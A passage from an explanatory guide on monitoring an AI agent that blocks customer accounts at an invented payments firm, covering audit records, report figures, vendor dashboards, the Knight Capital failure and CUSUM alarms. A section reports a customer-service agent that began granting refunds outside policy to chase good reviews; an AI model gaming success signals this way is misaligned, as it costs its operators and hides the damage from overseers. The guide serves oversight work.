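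An older mechanism called baggage also passes fields from one system to the next. AAIF warns that baggage travels further than people expect and should contain nothing sensitive. For example, a customer identifier in baggage could reach an outside company whose tool the agent calls.

Fields invented in-house are especially prone to error. Groves has seen token counts recorded under made-up names and fields named after internal jargon. He recommends checking the spans a system sends, for example with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares them with a list of permitted fields. The firm could run this check before each release and refuse any release whose block spans lack a customer class.

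### Keeping everything or a sample

Suppose the invented firm's agent handles 4,000 cases a week and requests 6,000 actions. An average case takes six model calls and five tool calls. The model receives the whole case again at each call, so much of the text repeats. At about 4 bytes per token, a year's records would take up roughly this much space:

| Invented figures | Size of each | Number a year | Total |
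|---|---|---|---|
| Action records | 2 kB | 312,000 actions | 0.6 GB |
| Traces without text | 12 kB | 208,000 cases | 2.5 GB |
| Text of each case, stored once | 64 kB | 208,000 cases | 13 GB |
| Text as sent at every model call | 240 kB | 208,000 cases | 50 GB |

Keeping the largest of these for a year would cost 18, assuming a price of 0.03 per gigabyte per month. Monitoring services can charge far more, but even at a hundred times that price the bill would be 1,800. Agents that work longer need more storage. AAIF mentions single runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at 300,000 tokens per case the firm would need about 250 GB.

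The firm can therefore keep every action record, and it should. A random 10% sample would usually miss both of the week's high-value blocks. It would also leave out most of the customers who appeal, who each need a record of their own case.

Sampling makes more sense for traces, though the timing matters. Some systems decide whether to keep a trace when it starts, before anyone knows whether the case will end in a block. The fields OpenTelemetry recommends supplying at that point for model calls, such as the operation and the model's name, don't help predict a block. A system that waits until the trace is complete can keep every case with a block and a tenth of the rest.

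### Full text, personal data and retention

The text of a case contains letters, invoices, identity documents and payment histories, so privacy is a stronger reason than cost to limit what the firm stores. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a firm can record no text (the default), record it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. The project recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or a large volume of records. Engineers can then look at traces without having access to customers' letters.

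The reference has to lead to the exact text the agent received. If it links to the phone shop's current register entry, an investigator would find no mismatch after the name is corrected. AAIF suggests a compact "context receipt" for each run, listing the versions of the prompt and tool list, the identifiers and versions of the documents retrieved, and which of those documents reached the model. An investigator can use the receipt to explain a decision only while the firm can still obtain those versions.

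OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common format for references from a span to text in a separate store. It recommends that software send the text to that store even when the system discards the span. The text would then remain without the span that refers to it, which is a good reason to put the reference in the action record too.

AAIF advises firms to keep full text only for failures, a sample of runs and deliberate debugging. This rule works poorly for wrongful blocks, since they don't look like failures when they happen. The payments firm could keep the text of every case for six months, or longer if an appeal is open, and then delete it. It could keep action records for several years, with a customer number in place of a name. The number still counts as personal data, because the firm can use it to identify the customer.

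The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows firms to keep personal data only as long as they need it, while anti-money-laundering laws can require them to keep some of the same data for years. A firm therefore has to set a retention period for each kind of record and automate deletion. It should also remove passwords and card numbers before any text leaves its systems, as AAIF recommends for sensitive data in general.

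### Records the agent cannot alter

The agent should have no credential for the store that holds its action records. The enforcement point writes to the store, and its credential should let it add entries but not change or delete them. Later facts, such as the phone shop's appeal, are added as new entries with the same action identifier. The phone shop's table combines three or four such entries into one view.

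An administrator might still be able to edit the store. The firm can make edits detectable with a hash, a short code computed from a text that changes if the text does. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if somebody changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next. A person with full access could recompute all the later hashes, so the firm should send the latest one to a separate system every day. If the firm stores text separately, the entry can hold the text's hash, so the firm can delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain of hashes.

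These measures protect entries after they are written, but they don't address entries that were false from the start or never written. OpenTelemetry (2026) warned in a November blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The payments firm can tell the difference by comparing its customer database with the store each night. If the database shows 57 new blocks and the store has entries for only 31, the other 26 either bypassed the enforcement point or went unrecorded.

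### Joining the records to customer and payment data

The later fields come from other systems. The appeals desk knows about the complaint, the payment system shows whether the customer came back, and the fraud team learns from banks whether there was a crime. Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, recommends shared identifiers such as a customer number, so a search for one customer finds all the related records.

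The identifier has to stay the same when a customer's account changes. Suppose the phone shop returns after its block and receives account 50331. Tracking by account number would count the shop as one customer lost and another gained, whereas its customer number, C-10586, shows that it came back.

The record must keep the customer's class as it was at the time of the block, because the block can change it. A high-value customer who can't trade for two months may drop out of the top 1% at the next calculation. If a report then used the current class, it would count the case as a block on an ordinary customer, and the figures for high-value customers would omit the most damaging mistakes.

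### A missing version number

In the invented firm, a developer rewrites the prompt on a Monday. On Wednesday, another developer changes the look-up tool to return 12 months of payments instead of 24. Both changes go to a random half of the cases at first. By the end of the month, the share of wrong blocks has risen from 2% to about 5.5%.

If the records lack version numbers, the firm has only the dates to go on. Everyone has heard about the new prompt, so the team restores the old one, and the errors continue. With version numbers, employees can re-examine 100 blocks from each combination:

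| Invented figures | Old look-up tool | New look-up tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2 wrong | 9 wrong |
| New prompt | 2 wrong | 9 wrong |

If a tool gives the agent only a year of history, the agent probably mistakes a regular seasonal peak for a sudden rise, and the fault lies with the tool. The tool's version number is also the one most likely to be missing from the record, because OpenTelemetry's tool-call fields don't include it. A change of model can be just as hard to trace if the firm stores only the model name it requested and the provider replaces the model behind that name.

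### Actions under an employee's login

In this example, a developer connects the agent to the account system during a trial, using the login of an analyst named Maria, and forgets to replace it. The account system then records Maria as the person who blocked the phone shop. Its statistics show no blocks by the agent and about 57 a day by her, some at three in the morning and some during her holiday. Her error rate suddenly looks very high, and a manager may ask her to explain decisions she never saw. Cancelling the agent's own credential doesn't stop it, because it is using Maria's login.

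If the firm kept the agent's traces, it might be able to tell the agent's blocks from Maria's by comparing the traces with the account system's log. Otherwise it has to guess from the time of each request and the computer that sent it. The record should have one field for the agent that acted and another for the employee, if any, on whose behalf it acted. The nightly comparison should also check that both systems list the same name for each block, because the totals can agree while the names differ.

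## Building reports for managers

No manager can read the 6,000 actions that the payments firm's agent requests each week, so the firm has to condense the action records into a page of figures. Whoever builds that page decides what to count, what to divide it by, which period to cover and which customers to group together. Each choice can make the same week look better or worse.

### From records to figures

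Suppose the wine importer has four accounts and the agent blocks all of them. The account system writes four log lines, or five if one call times out and the program retries it, but only one customer has lost access. A report on customers should therefore match records by customer number and count each customer once. A report on reviewers' workload should count requests instead, because a reviewer spends six minutes on each one, even when several concern the same customer.

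A count also needs a denominator. The firm divides its 400 weekly blocks by the number of active customers, meaning those who made or received a payment in the 90 days before the week began. In the invented example, all 200,000 customers were active. The list of active customers has to date from before the week because blocked customers can't trade and would otherwise start to drop out of it.

The firm can also divide the 400 blocks by the 4,000 cases the agent handled, which gives 10%. Comparing this rate with the share of customers blocked helps to locate a problem. If the monitoring software starts sending the agent twice as many cases and the agent blocks 800 customers, the share of customers blocked doubles, but the share of cases ending in a block stays at 10%. The firm should then check the alerts before the agent.

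The choice of period affects how serious a rate seems. A rate of 0.2% a week adds up to 20,800 blocks a year, or about one customer in ten if the agent never blocks anyone twice. Weekly figures show a sudden change sooner, while quarterly figures include enough cases to draw some conclusions about a small group. In a seasonal business, the same week last year may be a better comparison than last week.

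Ordinary customers make up 99% of the total, so any average over all customers mostly reflects them. The firm should show high-value customers separately, and perhaps also new customers, each line of business and each version of the agent. Rates for small groups fluctuate widely, so the report should print the count beside every rate. In a group of 50 newly registered florists, for example, a single block gives a rate of 2%, ten times the firm's average.

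### Six figures and what they can hide

The block rate is the number of customers blocked in a period divided by the number active in it. The value-weighted block rate replaces the number of customers with their yearly revenue. In a normal week of the invented example:

block rate = 400 / 200,000 = 0.20%

value-weighted block rate = 299,000 / 199,000,000 = 0.15%

The firm needs both, because very different events can move one of them by the same amount.

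| Invented week | Block rate | Value-weighted block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.200% | 0.150% |
| 398 more ordinary customers blocked | 0.399% | 0.250% |
| 4 more high-value customers blocked | 0.202% | 0.251% |

A manager who saw only the right-hand column couldn't tell whether the agent had locked out four large companies or nearly 400 small ones. A manager who saw only the middle column would miss the four large companies.

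Neither rate shows whether the blocks were correct. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed or appealed blocks that the firm reverses, comes closer, but it depends heavily on which blocks are reviewed. Suppose the firm decides 20 appeals in a week and reverses 4 of the blocks (20%). It also re-examines 50 blocks chosen at random and reverses 1 (2%). The combined overturn rate is 5 out of 70, or 7%. If the firm instead re-examines 100 random blocks and reverses 2, the combined rate falls to 5%, although the agent is making as many mistakes as before. The rates for appeals and random checks therefore belong on separate lines. Only the random check estimates how often the agent is wrong, because customers who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

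Time to restore is the time between a wrongful block and the customer regaining full access. The phone shop waited nine days, but a report that counts from its appeal would show six. An average or median leaves out customers who are still waiting. If the appeals desk puts difficult cases aside, the median improves while those customers wait longer. The report should therefore also show the longest wait and the number of old appeals still open.

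The guard rail refusal rate is the number of refused requests divided by all requests. A low rate may mean that the agent works well within its limits, but it may also mean that a rule stopped applying after a software change or that some actions now bypass the enforcement point. A sudden rise can come from a single case in which a confused agent repeats the same request 20 times, so it helps to know how many cases the refusals came from.

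The share approved by people is the number of requests that reviewers approved divided by the number they decided. A reviewer who hardly reads the cases can still produce a share of 98%, so the figure belongs next to the results of the planted test cases. The share also excludes actions that never reached a reviewer, including about nine in ten blocks at this firm.

### A weekly report for a normal week

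This report covers 16 to 22 March 2026 in the invented firm.

| Figure | This week | Past 13 weeks | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers blocked | 400 of 200,000 (0.20%) | 0.20% a week | Whether to look for a change in the agent, its tools or the alerts |
| High-value customers blocked | 2 of 2,000 (0.10%) | 0.10% a week | Whether a manager should reread the cases |
| Value-weighted block rate | 0.15% | 0.15% a week | Whether to change the circuit breaker's revenue limit |
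| Wrong blocks in the random check | 1 of 50 | 13 of 650 (2.0%) | Whether the agent may still block ordinary customers alone |
| Blocks reversed on appeal | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 260 (20%) | Which kinds of evidence the rules should treat as weak |
| Median time to restore (longest) | 4 days (31) | 5 days (44) | Whether to move staff to the appeals desk |
| Appeals open for more than 7 days | 6 | 7 on average | The same |
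| Requests refused by guard rails | 180 of 6,000, from 120 cases | 2.9% | Whether to change a rule or the agent's instructions |
| Block requests approved by reviewers | 42 of 43 (98%) | 98% | Read with the next line |
| Planted errors caught | 1 of 1 | 9 of 13 (69%) | Whether reviewers need fewer cases, a better screen or training |
| Fraud on releases made 8 weeks earlier | 21,000 | 20,000 a week | Whether to change the cap on releases |

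Below the table, the firm lists what changed during the week, such as a new version of the prompt or a rule. It also notes whether the nightly comparison with the customer database matched all 400 blocks, since the other figures are of little use if records are missing.

Some lines in the report are useful only over a full quarter. If one block in 50 is wrong in a week, the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. If 13 in 650 are wrong over 13 weeks, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.4%. The firm had decided that ordinary blocks need a review if more than 5.7% of them are wrong, so the quarterly figure supports leaving the agent's freedom as it is. The weekly range is too wide to show whether the error rate is above that threshold.

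The random check also gives a rough estimate of how many wrongly blocked customers the firm never hears from. The agent placed 5,200 blocks in the 13 weeks, and at a 2% error rate about 104 of them were wrong. The firm reversed 65, which leaves about 39 customers locked out by mistake. This estimate is weak because the number of wrong blocks could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 175, so the remainder might be close to zero or above 100. It's still worth including because no other line in the report counts people who left without complaining.

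The last line looks back eight weeks because fraud takes that long to surface. Figures for last week's releases would nearly always look excellent.

A report for managers should leave out any figure if nobody can name a decision it would change. For example, the number of tokens the agent used matters to whoever pays the bill, but here it would only distract from the actions the guard rails blocked.

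### Six categories of monitoring

The weekly report mostly covers whether the agent makes the right decisions. NIST, the US standards institute, provides a broader list of what to monitor. It held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' statements with 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column are for the invented firm.

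| Category | What it covers | Example at the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong blocks in the random check |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure gives steady service | Minutes in which the agent could not reach the account system |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Planted errors that reviewers caught |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Customers' letters that contained hidden instructions |
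| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Case texts kept after their deletion date |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects outside the system | Employees who went unpaid because of a block on their employer |

The weekly report leaves out operational, security and compliance figures, which is reasonable if someone else receives them. Large-scale impacts are harder to report. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that incident reports can't capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may go unnoticed in any single case. The harm from wrongly blocking small traders is close to this.

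Practitioners at the workshops lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when performance had worsened. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare a live system with, because these often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Both problems apply to blocks, and the random check can supply some of the missing answers. Asking customers is not an easy substitute, as one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

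Participants also named two traps in choosing figures. The streetlight effect means looking where data is easy to get, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. NIST's publication compiles these views from notes of the discussions. It doesn't count how many firms have each problem or test any remedy, so it's more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what works.

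### What current products display

The streetlight effect is easy to find in commercial dashboards, which mostly show what the vendor's own software can log.

GitLab, whose platform companies use to write and store software, has an AI Governance Dashboard in beta. Three tiles at the top show the total number of active agents, sessions and tool calls for the last 7 or 30 days, and the change from the previous period. Further down, a manager can see whether developers use approved agents and which projects have the most agent activity. For GitLab's own agents, the manager can also open a session to see the developer's prompt, the tools called, the model used and the project changed.

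All of this data measures activity. A jump in tool calls could mean that a team has adopted a useful agent or that an agent is stuck in a loop. The 11 event types listed in GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* also record activity, such as a session starting or a tool failing. None records whether the resulting code later broke something for a customer.

The dashboard does show who was responsible. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, an agent's events normally appear under a service account, and a separate field names the person who started the session. This separation would have spared Maria the blame for the agent's blocks. But storage of these events is off by default, so a firm that never turns it on may have no stored history when it needs one.

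IBM says upcoming releases of watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI risks, will include monitoring for agents. The feature tracks an agent's decisions and performance and raises an alert when a measure crosses a threshold. In IBM's example, the system flags a purchasing agent's attempt to approve a supplier's contract that it isn't authorized to approve. Security findings, such as blocked attacks, appear beside the firm's record of approving the agent. This monitoring is more closely tied to business consequences than a count of sessions, but it concerns breaches of the agent's limits. If an agent blocked the wrong customers while staying within its limits, the system wouldn't raise an alert unless the firm had supplied a measure for that error.

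ServiceNow, which sells software for service desks, comes closest to measuring effects on customers. The March 2026 version of its *AI Agent Analytics dashboard* has dozens of charts of executions, errors and response times. It also shows customer satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the agent resolved the request, and whether the user was frustrated. But an AI system infers these scores from the conversation instead of asking customers. It might well record high satisfaction for a customer who thanks the agent and then finds the account still blocked.

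Its efficiency figure can also mislead, because it compares the average time to close tasks with an agent's help to the average time without it, even if the tasks differ in difficulty. If easy tasks take 10 minutes and hard ones take 60, with or without an agent, and agents help with all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, the dashboard shows a gain of 83% although nobody works any faster. The dashboard also counts "blocked executions", which are agent runs that security controls stopped, not customers who lost access. This figure is similar to the share of actions refused by guard rails, but it is a raw count that isn't divided by the total.

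Adobe's *Agentic AI Monitoring dashboard* has views for users, feedback and the credits that agents consume. Collibra's *AI Command Center Agents dashboard* keeps technical signals about agents separate from a business dashboard. Collibra warns that people with different viewing permissions may see different numbers, so two managers could argue over a discrepancy caused only by their access rights.

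None of these displays would show the payments firm how many honest customers it had blocked, because that number has to come from the firm's own appeals, payment histories and random checks. A bought dashboard can cover sessions, errors and costs, but the firm has to build the report lines about its customers itself.

### The refund agent and the good review

An agent can make a satisfaction score look good by granting refunds it shouldn't. Amla (2026), in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, describes a customer who talked a customer-service agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review. The agent connected the refund with the praise and began to grant refunds more freely, including some that company policy did not allow. Nobody had hacked the agent, and by Amla's account it broke none of the rules it had been given, but those rules did not stop it from pursuing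 the signs of success it could observe.

Amla, an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, presents the case as recent but doesn't name the firm involved or give any figures. He also doesn't explain how the agent learned from the review. Online praise doesn't change a language model by itself, so the firm presumably fed reviews back to the agent, through a memory of past cases or further training. The case is best read as an example of a plausible failure, since it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

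Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 complaints a week and refunds 100 of them, at 40 each. A few months later, it refunds 250 a week. The average satisfaction score has risen from 4.1 to 4.5, but the weekly cost of refunds has risen from 4,000 to 10,000. A manager who sees only the score would probably miss the extra cost and give the agent more complaints to handle.

A report should pair each target with a figure that gets worse when a person or the agent reaches the target in the wrong way.

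| Target | How it can improve for the wrong reason | Figure to show beside it |
|---|---|---|
| High customer satisfaction | The agent grants refunds outside policy | Share of refunds outside policy |
| Low fraud losses | The agent blocks more honest customers | Wrong blocks in the random check |
| Few blocks reversed on appeal | The firm makes the appeal form hard to find | Appeals per 100 blocks |
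| Short time to restore | The appeals desk leaves hard cases open | Appeals open for more than 7 days |
| Many cases closed per day | The agent closes cases it has barely examined | Cases reopened within 30 days |
| Quick reviews | Reviewers approve without reading | Planted errors caught |

A pair of figures helps only if the second is harder to manipulate than the first, so the team that runs the agent should not choose the blocks for the random check or judge them. The pair makes it difficult to improve one figure at the other's expense without anyone noticing, but the firm still has to decide how much fraud to accept to spare one honest customer.

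### Three readers and three speeds

The weekly report suits a meeting, but people who work with the agent need some of its figures sooner and others less often.

An operator watches the agent during the day and can act within minutes. The operator's screen at the payments firm might show today's blocks against the cap of 80, the yearly revenue of customers blocked today against the breaker's limit of 150,000, the number of requests waiting for approval, and the time of the latest action record. The manager of account reviews looks once a day at every high-value block, the refusals under each rule, and new appeals. Executives or the board need a monthly page with the estimated number of wrongful blocks, fraud losses, customers lost, serious incidents, and any change in what the agent may do alone. They should hear about a serious incident the same day, because a monthly report would come too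 late for them to act.

Products don't always refresh the most important figures fastest. ServiceNow updates response times every 15 minutes but most other indicators only once a day. An operator could learn within 15 minutes that an agent had slowed down, but not until the next day that it was closing far more tasks than usual.

### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

A day's delay can be far too long. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The company was using conventional trading software, not an AI agent, but the case is unusually well documented in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

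In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the system that sends orders to the market. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

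At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them. According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented what followed with a procedure that made the messages part of its monitoring, or with a simple double-check of the installation.

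When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

Senior employees did see a problem on their monitoring screen, where a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the screen did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and it produced no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. While the technical team looked for the cause, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the fault spread to them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty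 without admitting or denying the findings.

### Giving every alert an owner

Ninety-seven messages in an hour and a half is about one a minute, and anyone assigned to read them would have found them hard to miss. When a message goes to a group, each recipient can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops described the same uncertainty about AI systems. They asked who was responsible for fixing an incident and found it unclear what should happen after monitoring detected an anomaly.

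The payments firm can decide in advance who receives each alert. When the circuit breaker trips, the alert goes to a named operator on duty. If the operator doesn't confirm it within 10 minutes, it goes to the manager of account reviews, and after another 10 minutes to the head of operations. The message gives the figure, its limit and the first step to take. Repeated messages about one fault are combined into a single alert with a counter, so 97 e-mails become one item marked "97 times". Once a month the firm sends a test alert without warning and records how long someone takes to respond.

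The owner should also change the threshold or remove the alert if the last 20 alerts led to no action, because people soon learn to ignore it. Thresholds are harder to set for rare events, such as blocks on high-value customers, because if two a week is normal, four may still be chance.

An owner who lacks the authority to act on a message can only forward it. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff needed but lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The operator at the payments firm should be able to suspend the agent's blocks without asking anyone, and should know beforehand that a false alarm won't be held against them.

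## Detecting an unusual rate of blocks among high-value customers

At the invented payments firm, a new version of the agent goes live on a Monday. Over the next seven days it blocks 12 high-value customers, up from the usual 2, while the number of other customers it blocks stays at 398. The reviewers approve all 12 requests because the update also changed a tool that supplies data to their screen, so they see the same misleading figures as the agent.

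| Invented figures | Normal week | Week after the update | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 400 | 410 | 0.5 |
| High-value blocks | 2 | 12 | 7.1 |
| Yearly revenue of the customers blocked | 299,000 | 799,000 | 7.0 |

The weekly total of blocks has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 20, and in over half of normal weeks the total differs from its average by more than 10. A manager who looks only at the chart of total blocks would therefore not notice ten extra blocks. The same ten blocks stand out clearly in the count of blocked high-value customers and in the revenue figure.

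### How often chance would produce 12 blocks

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is m, the chance of exactly n events is

P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The standard deviation is the square root of m, which is 20 for an average of 400 and 1.4 for an average of 2. With two high-value blocks in an average week, the chances are:

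| Blocks in a week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Four or more blocks occur in about one week in seven, so a single week with four is not a cause for concern. Twelve or more would occur by chance about 1.4 times in a million weeks, which practically rules out luck if the assumptions hold. The agent may still not be at fault, because a wave of real fraud would also raise the count.

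### An alarm for single days

A simple alarm goes off when the agent blocks three or more high-value customers in one day, the same threshold that trips the firm's circuit breaker. The Poisson formula gives how often the alarm will go off, based on the average number of blocks a day, which is 2/7 in normal times and 12/7 after the update.

| Chance on one day | Normal | After the update |
|---|---|---|
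| No high-value block | 75.1% | 18.0% |
| One | 21.5% | 30.9% |
| Two | 3.1% | 26.5% |
| Three or more | 0.31% | 24.7% |

In normal times, the alarm goes off on 0.31% of days, or about 1.1 false alarms a year (0.0031 × 365). After the update, it has a 24.7% chance of going off each day, so it detects the fault after about 4 days on average (1 / 0.247).

If the agent blocks an average of 12 high-value customers a week, about one week in seven has no day with three or more such blocks. In the example week, the agent blocks 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 high-value customers from Monday to Sunday, and neither the alarm nor the circuit breaker trips.

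### Control charts

A control chart plots a number over time, with a centre line at its normal average and limits usually three standard deviations above and below. Somebody investigates when a point falls outside the limits. For the firm's total blocks, the limits are 340 and 460, so 410 is within the normal range. For weekly high-value blocks, the upper limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41 = 6.2, so a week with 7 or more triggers an alarm. A count that high occurs by chance about once in four years.

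The lower limit for high-value blocks would be below zero, so the chart can't show that the agent has stopped blocking high-value fraudsters. The firm needs a separate rule for this. Four weeks in a row without a high-value block would happen by chance only about 3 times in 10,000, and would justify checking the agent.

A control chart is easy to explain and works well for large, sudden changes, but it compares each point with the limit separately. If high-value blocks rise from two a week to four, most weeks still stay below the limit, and the chart doesn't flag that they are all slightly high.

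### The cumulative-sum method

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they amount to something. Each day the firm takes yesterday's sum, adds today's blocks and subtracts a fixed allowance k. If the result is negative, it becomes zero, so quiet periods don't build up credit that could hide a later rise:

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + blocks today − k)

The alarm goes off when C reaches a limit h. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice of k as

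k = (m₁ − m₀) / ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₀ is the normal average and m₁ is the raised average that the firm wants to catch. If the firm wants to catch a tripling, from 0.286 to 0.857 blocks a day, k is 0.571 / 1.099 = 0.52, or roughly 0.5. It sets h at 4.

| Day | High-value blocks | Change (blocks − 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Saturday | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sunday | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
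| Monday (update) | 2 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tuesday | 1 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Wednesday | 2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| Thursday | 2 | +1.5 | 5.0: alarm |

The alarm goes off on Thursday, after seven blocks, although no single day looked unusual. The firm can still prevent the five more blocks that would otherwise follow by Sunday.

Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but slows detection. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how to choose h by simulation. The firm generates many series of normal data, calculates the sum for each without applying a limit, and records the highest value each sum reaches. If the firm accepts a false alarm in 5% of periods as long as the simulated series, it sets h to the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

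The next table compares the three rules on the invented figures, assuming that blocks are independent and that the rise starts on the first day of a week.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Average delay if blocks double to 4 a week | Average delay if blocks rise to 12 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in a day | 1.1 | 49 days | 4 days |
| Weekly control chart, 7 or more | 0.2 | 63 days | 7 days |
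| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 4 | 0.8 | 28 days | 4 days |

The daily rule detects a sixfold rise as quickly as CUSUM and is much easier to explain to the operator on duty. CUSUM is clearly better at detecting a doubling, and it leaves fewer large faults undetected after a week, about 6% compared with 14%. The firm can use both, with the daily rule in the circuit breaker and CUSUM to alert the manager.

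Faults are most likely just after an update, so CUSUM can begin with a head start. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance* describes this technique for flu monitoring. If the payments firm resets the sum to 2 instead of 0 at each update, the average delay for this fault falls from 4 days to about 2.5. In the example, the alarm would go off on Tuesday. However, the head start also causes a false alarm after about 8% of harmless updates.

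### When the normal rate is uncertain

These calculations assume that the firm knows the normal average, but it has to estimate the average from past records, and the estimate is imprecise when counts are small. If the firm has 13 weeks of records with 26 high-value blocks, the true average could plausibly be from 1.3 to 2.9 a week. At 2.9, the daily rule would give about three false alarms a year instead of one. A full year of records narrows the range to between 1.6 and 2.4.

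Heidema and colleagues studied this problem using reports of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, among travellers returning from 86 countries. With ordinary CUSUM limits, they got 26 alarms, 14 for real outbreaks and 12 false. When they raised the limits to allow for the uncertain averages, they got 10 alarms, 9 for real outbreaks and one false. They counted an outbreak as real if they could find published reports of it, so some of the "false" alarms may have been outbreaks that nobody wrote about. The payments firm might reasonably prefer the more sensitive version for high-value customers, because a false alarm takes some staff time, while each wrongful block in this group costs 15,000.

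**Very small groups.** A group of 50 newly registered florists would normally see one block in ten weeks. If the baseline contains no blocks, the estimated average is zero and the first block sets off the alarm. Heidema and colleagues avoid this by calculating as if the baseline had contained half an event. The firm could also combine similar trades, count blocks over a quarter, or have an employee read every block, which takes a few minutes a month.

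If alerts on high-value customers double every December, the daily rule is about six times as likely to give a false alarm on a December day. Comparing with the previous December helps, but seasonal patterns can differ from one year to the next (Burr, Graves and colleagues, 2006, *Accounting for seasonal patterns in syndromic surveillance data for outbreak detection*). The day of the week matters too. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* separates weekdays from weekends and holidays, and compares each day with a seven-day average that ends two days earlier. The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak from raising the average they are compared with.

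An average that follows recent weeks can miss a slow rise in blocks. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated a group of agents that learned from one another while one gradually began to give useless answers. A chart with fixed limits raised repeated alarms about normal learning. A chart with moving limits caught the bad agent when it changed within 10 steps, but mostly missed it when the same change took 800 steps, because the limits moved with it. The payments firm can guard against a slow rise by also comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

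Blocks on linked companies come in clusters, so they aren't independent. Suppose the agent always blocks a high-value company and its subsidiary together, and this happens once a week on average. The average is still two blocks a week, but the daily rule gives 3.4 false alarms a year instead of 1.1. Twelve or more blocks would occur by chance in about 6 of every 10,000 weeks, instead of 1.4 in a million. The firm can check for clusters by comparing the variance of its weekly counts (the square of the standard deviation) with their average. The two are about equal in Poisson data, but in this example the variance would be twice the average. Counting each set of linked companies as one event solves most of the problem.

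### Forty groups instead of one

The firm may want to watch new customers, exporters, florists and many other groups in the same way. If it applies the daily rule to 40 groups that each have about two blocks a week, it will get about 46 false alarms a year (40 groups × 1.15 each). That is nearly one a week, and employees would soon stop reading them.

A stricter limit of four blocks a day reduces false alarms to a total of about three a year across 40 groups, but the rule then takes more than 10 days on average to catch the fault in the example. Marín and Chaudhary use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. For five groups and an overall chance of 5%, each group gets 1%.

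The firm could keep the limit of three for high-value customers, where mistakes are most expensive, and use four for the other 39 groups. This would give about four false alarms a year. It should also merge alarms that come from the same blocks, since a new customer who exports flowers, for example, belongs to three groups.

Marín and Chaudhary also propose a test that compares one group's block rate with everyone else's and raises an alert only if the difference is statistically significant and larger than 25 percentage points. That threshold may suit their worked example, an agent that normally turns down 12% of loan applications. But the test would never raise an alert at the payments firm, where the agent blocks only 0.6% of high-value customers in a week even after the faulty update. A firm that adopts a ready-made test therefore has to check whether the thresholds suit events as rare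 as those it monitors.

Since 2007, Imperial College London has applied CUSUM to deaths in English hospitals across 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. The college doesn't alert a hospital trust if it expected fewer than five deaths or had alerted the trust to the same problem in the previous nine months. With around 135 trusts, chance alone could still produce about 16 alarms a year, compared with the roughly 90 that the system generated.

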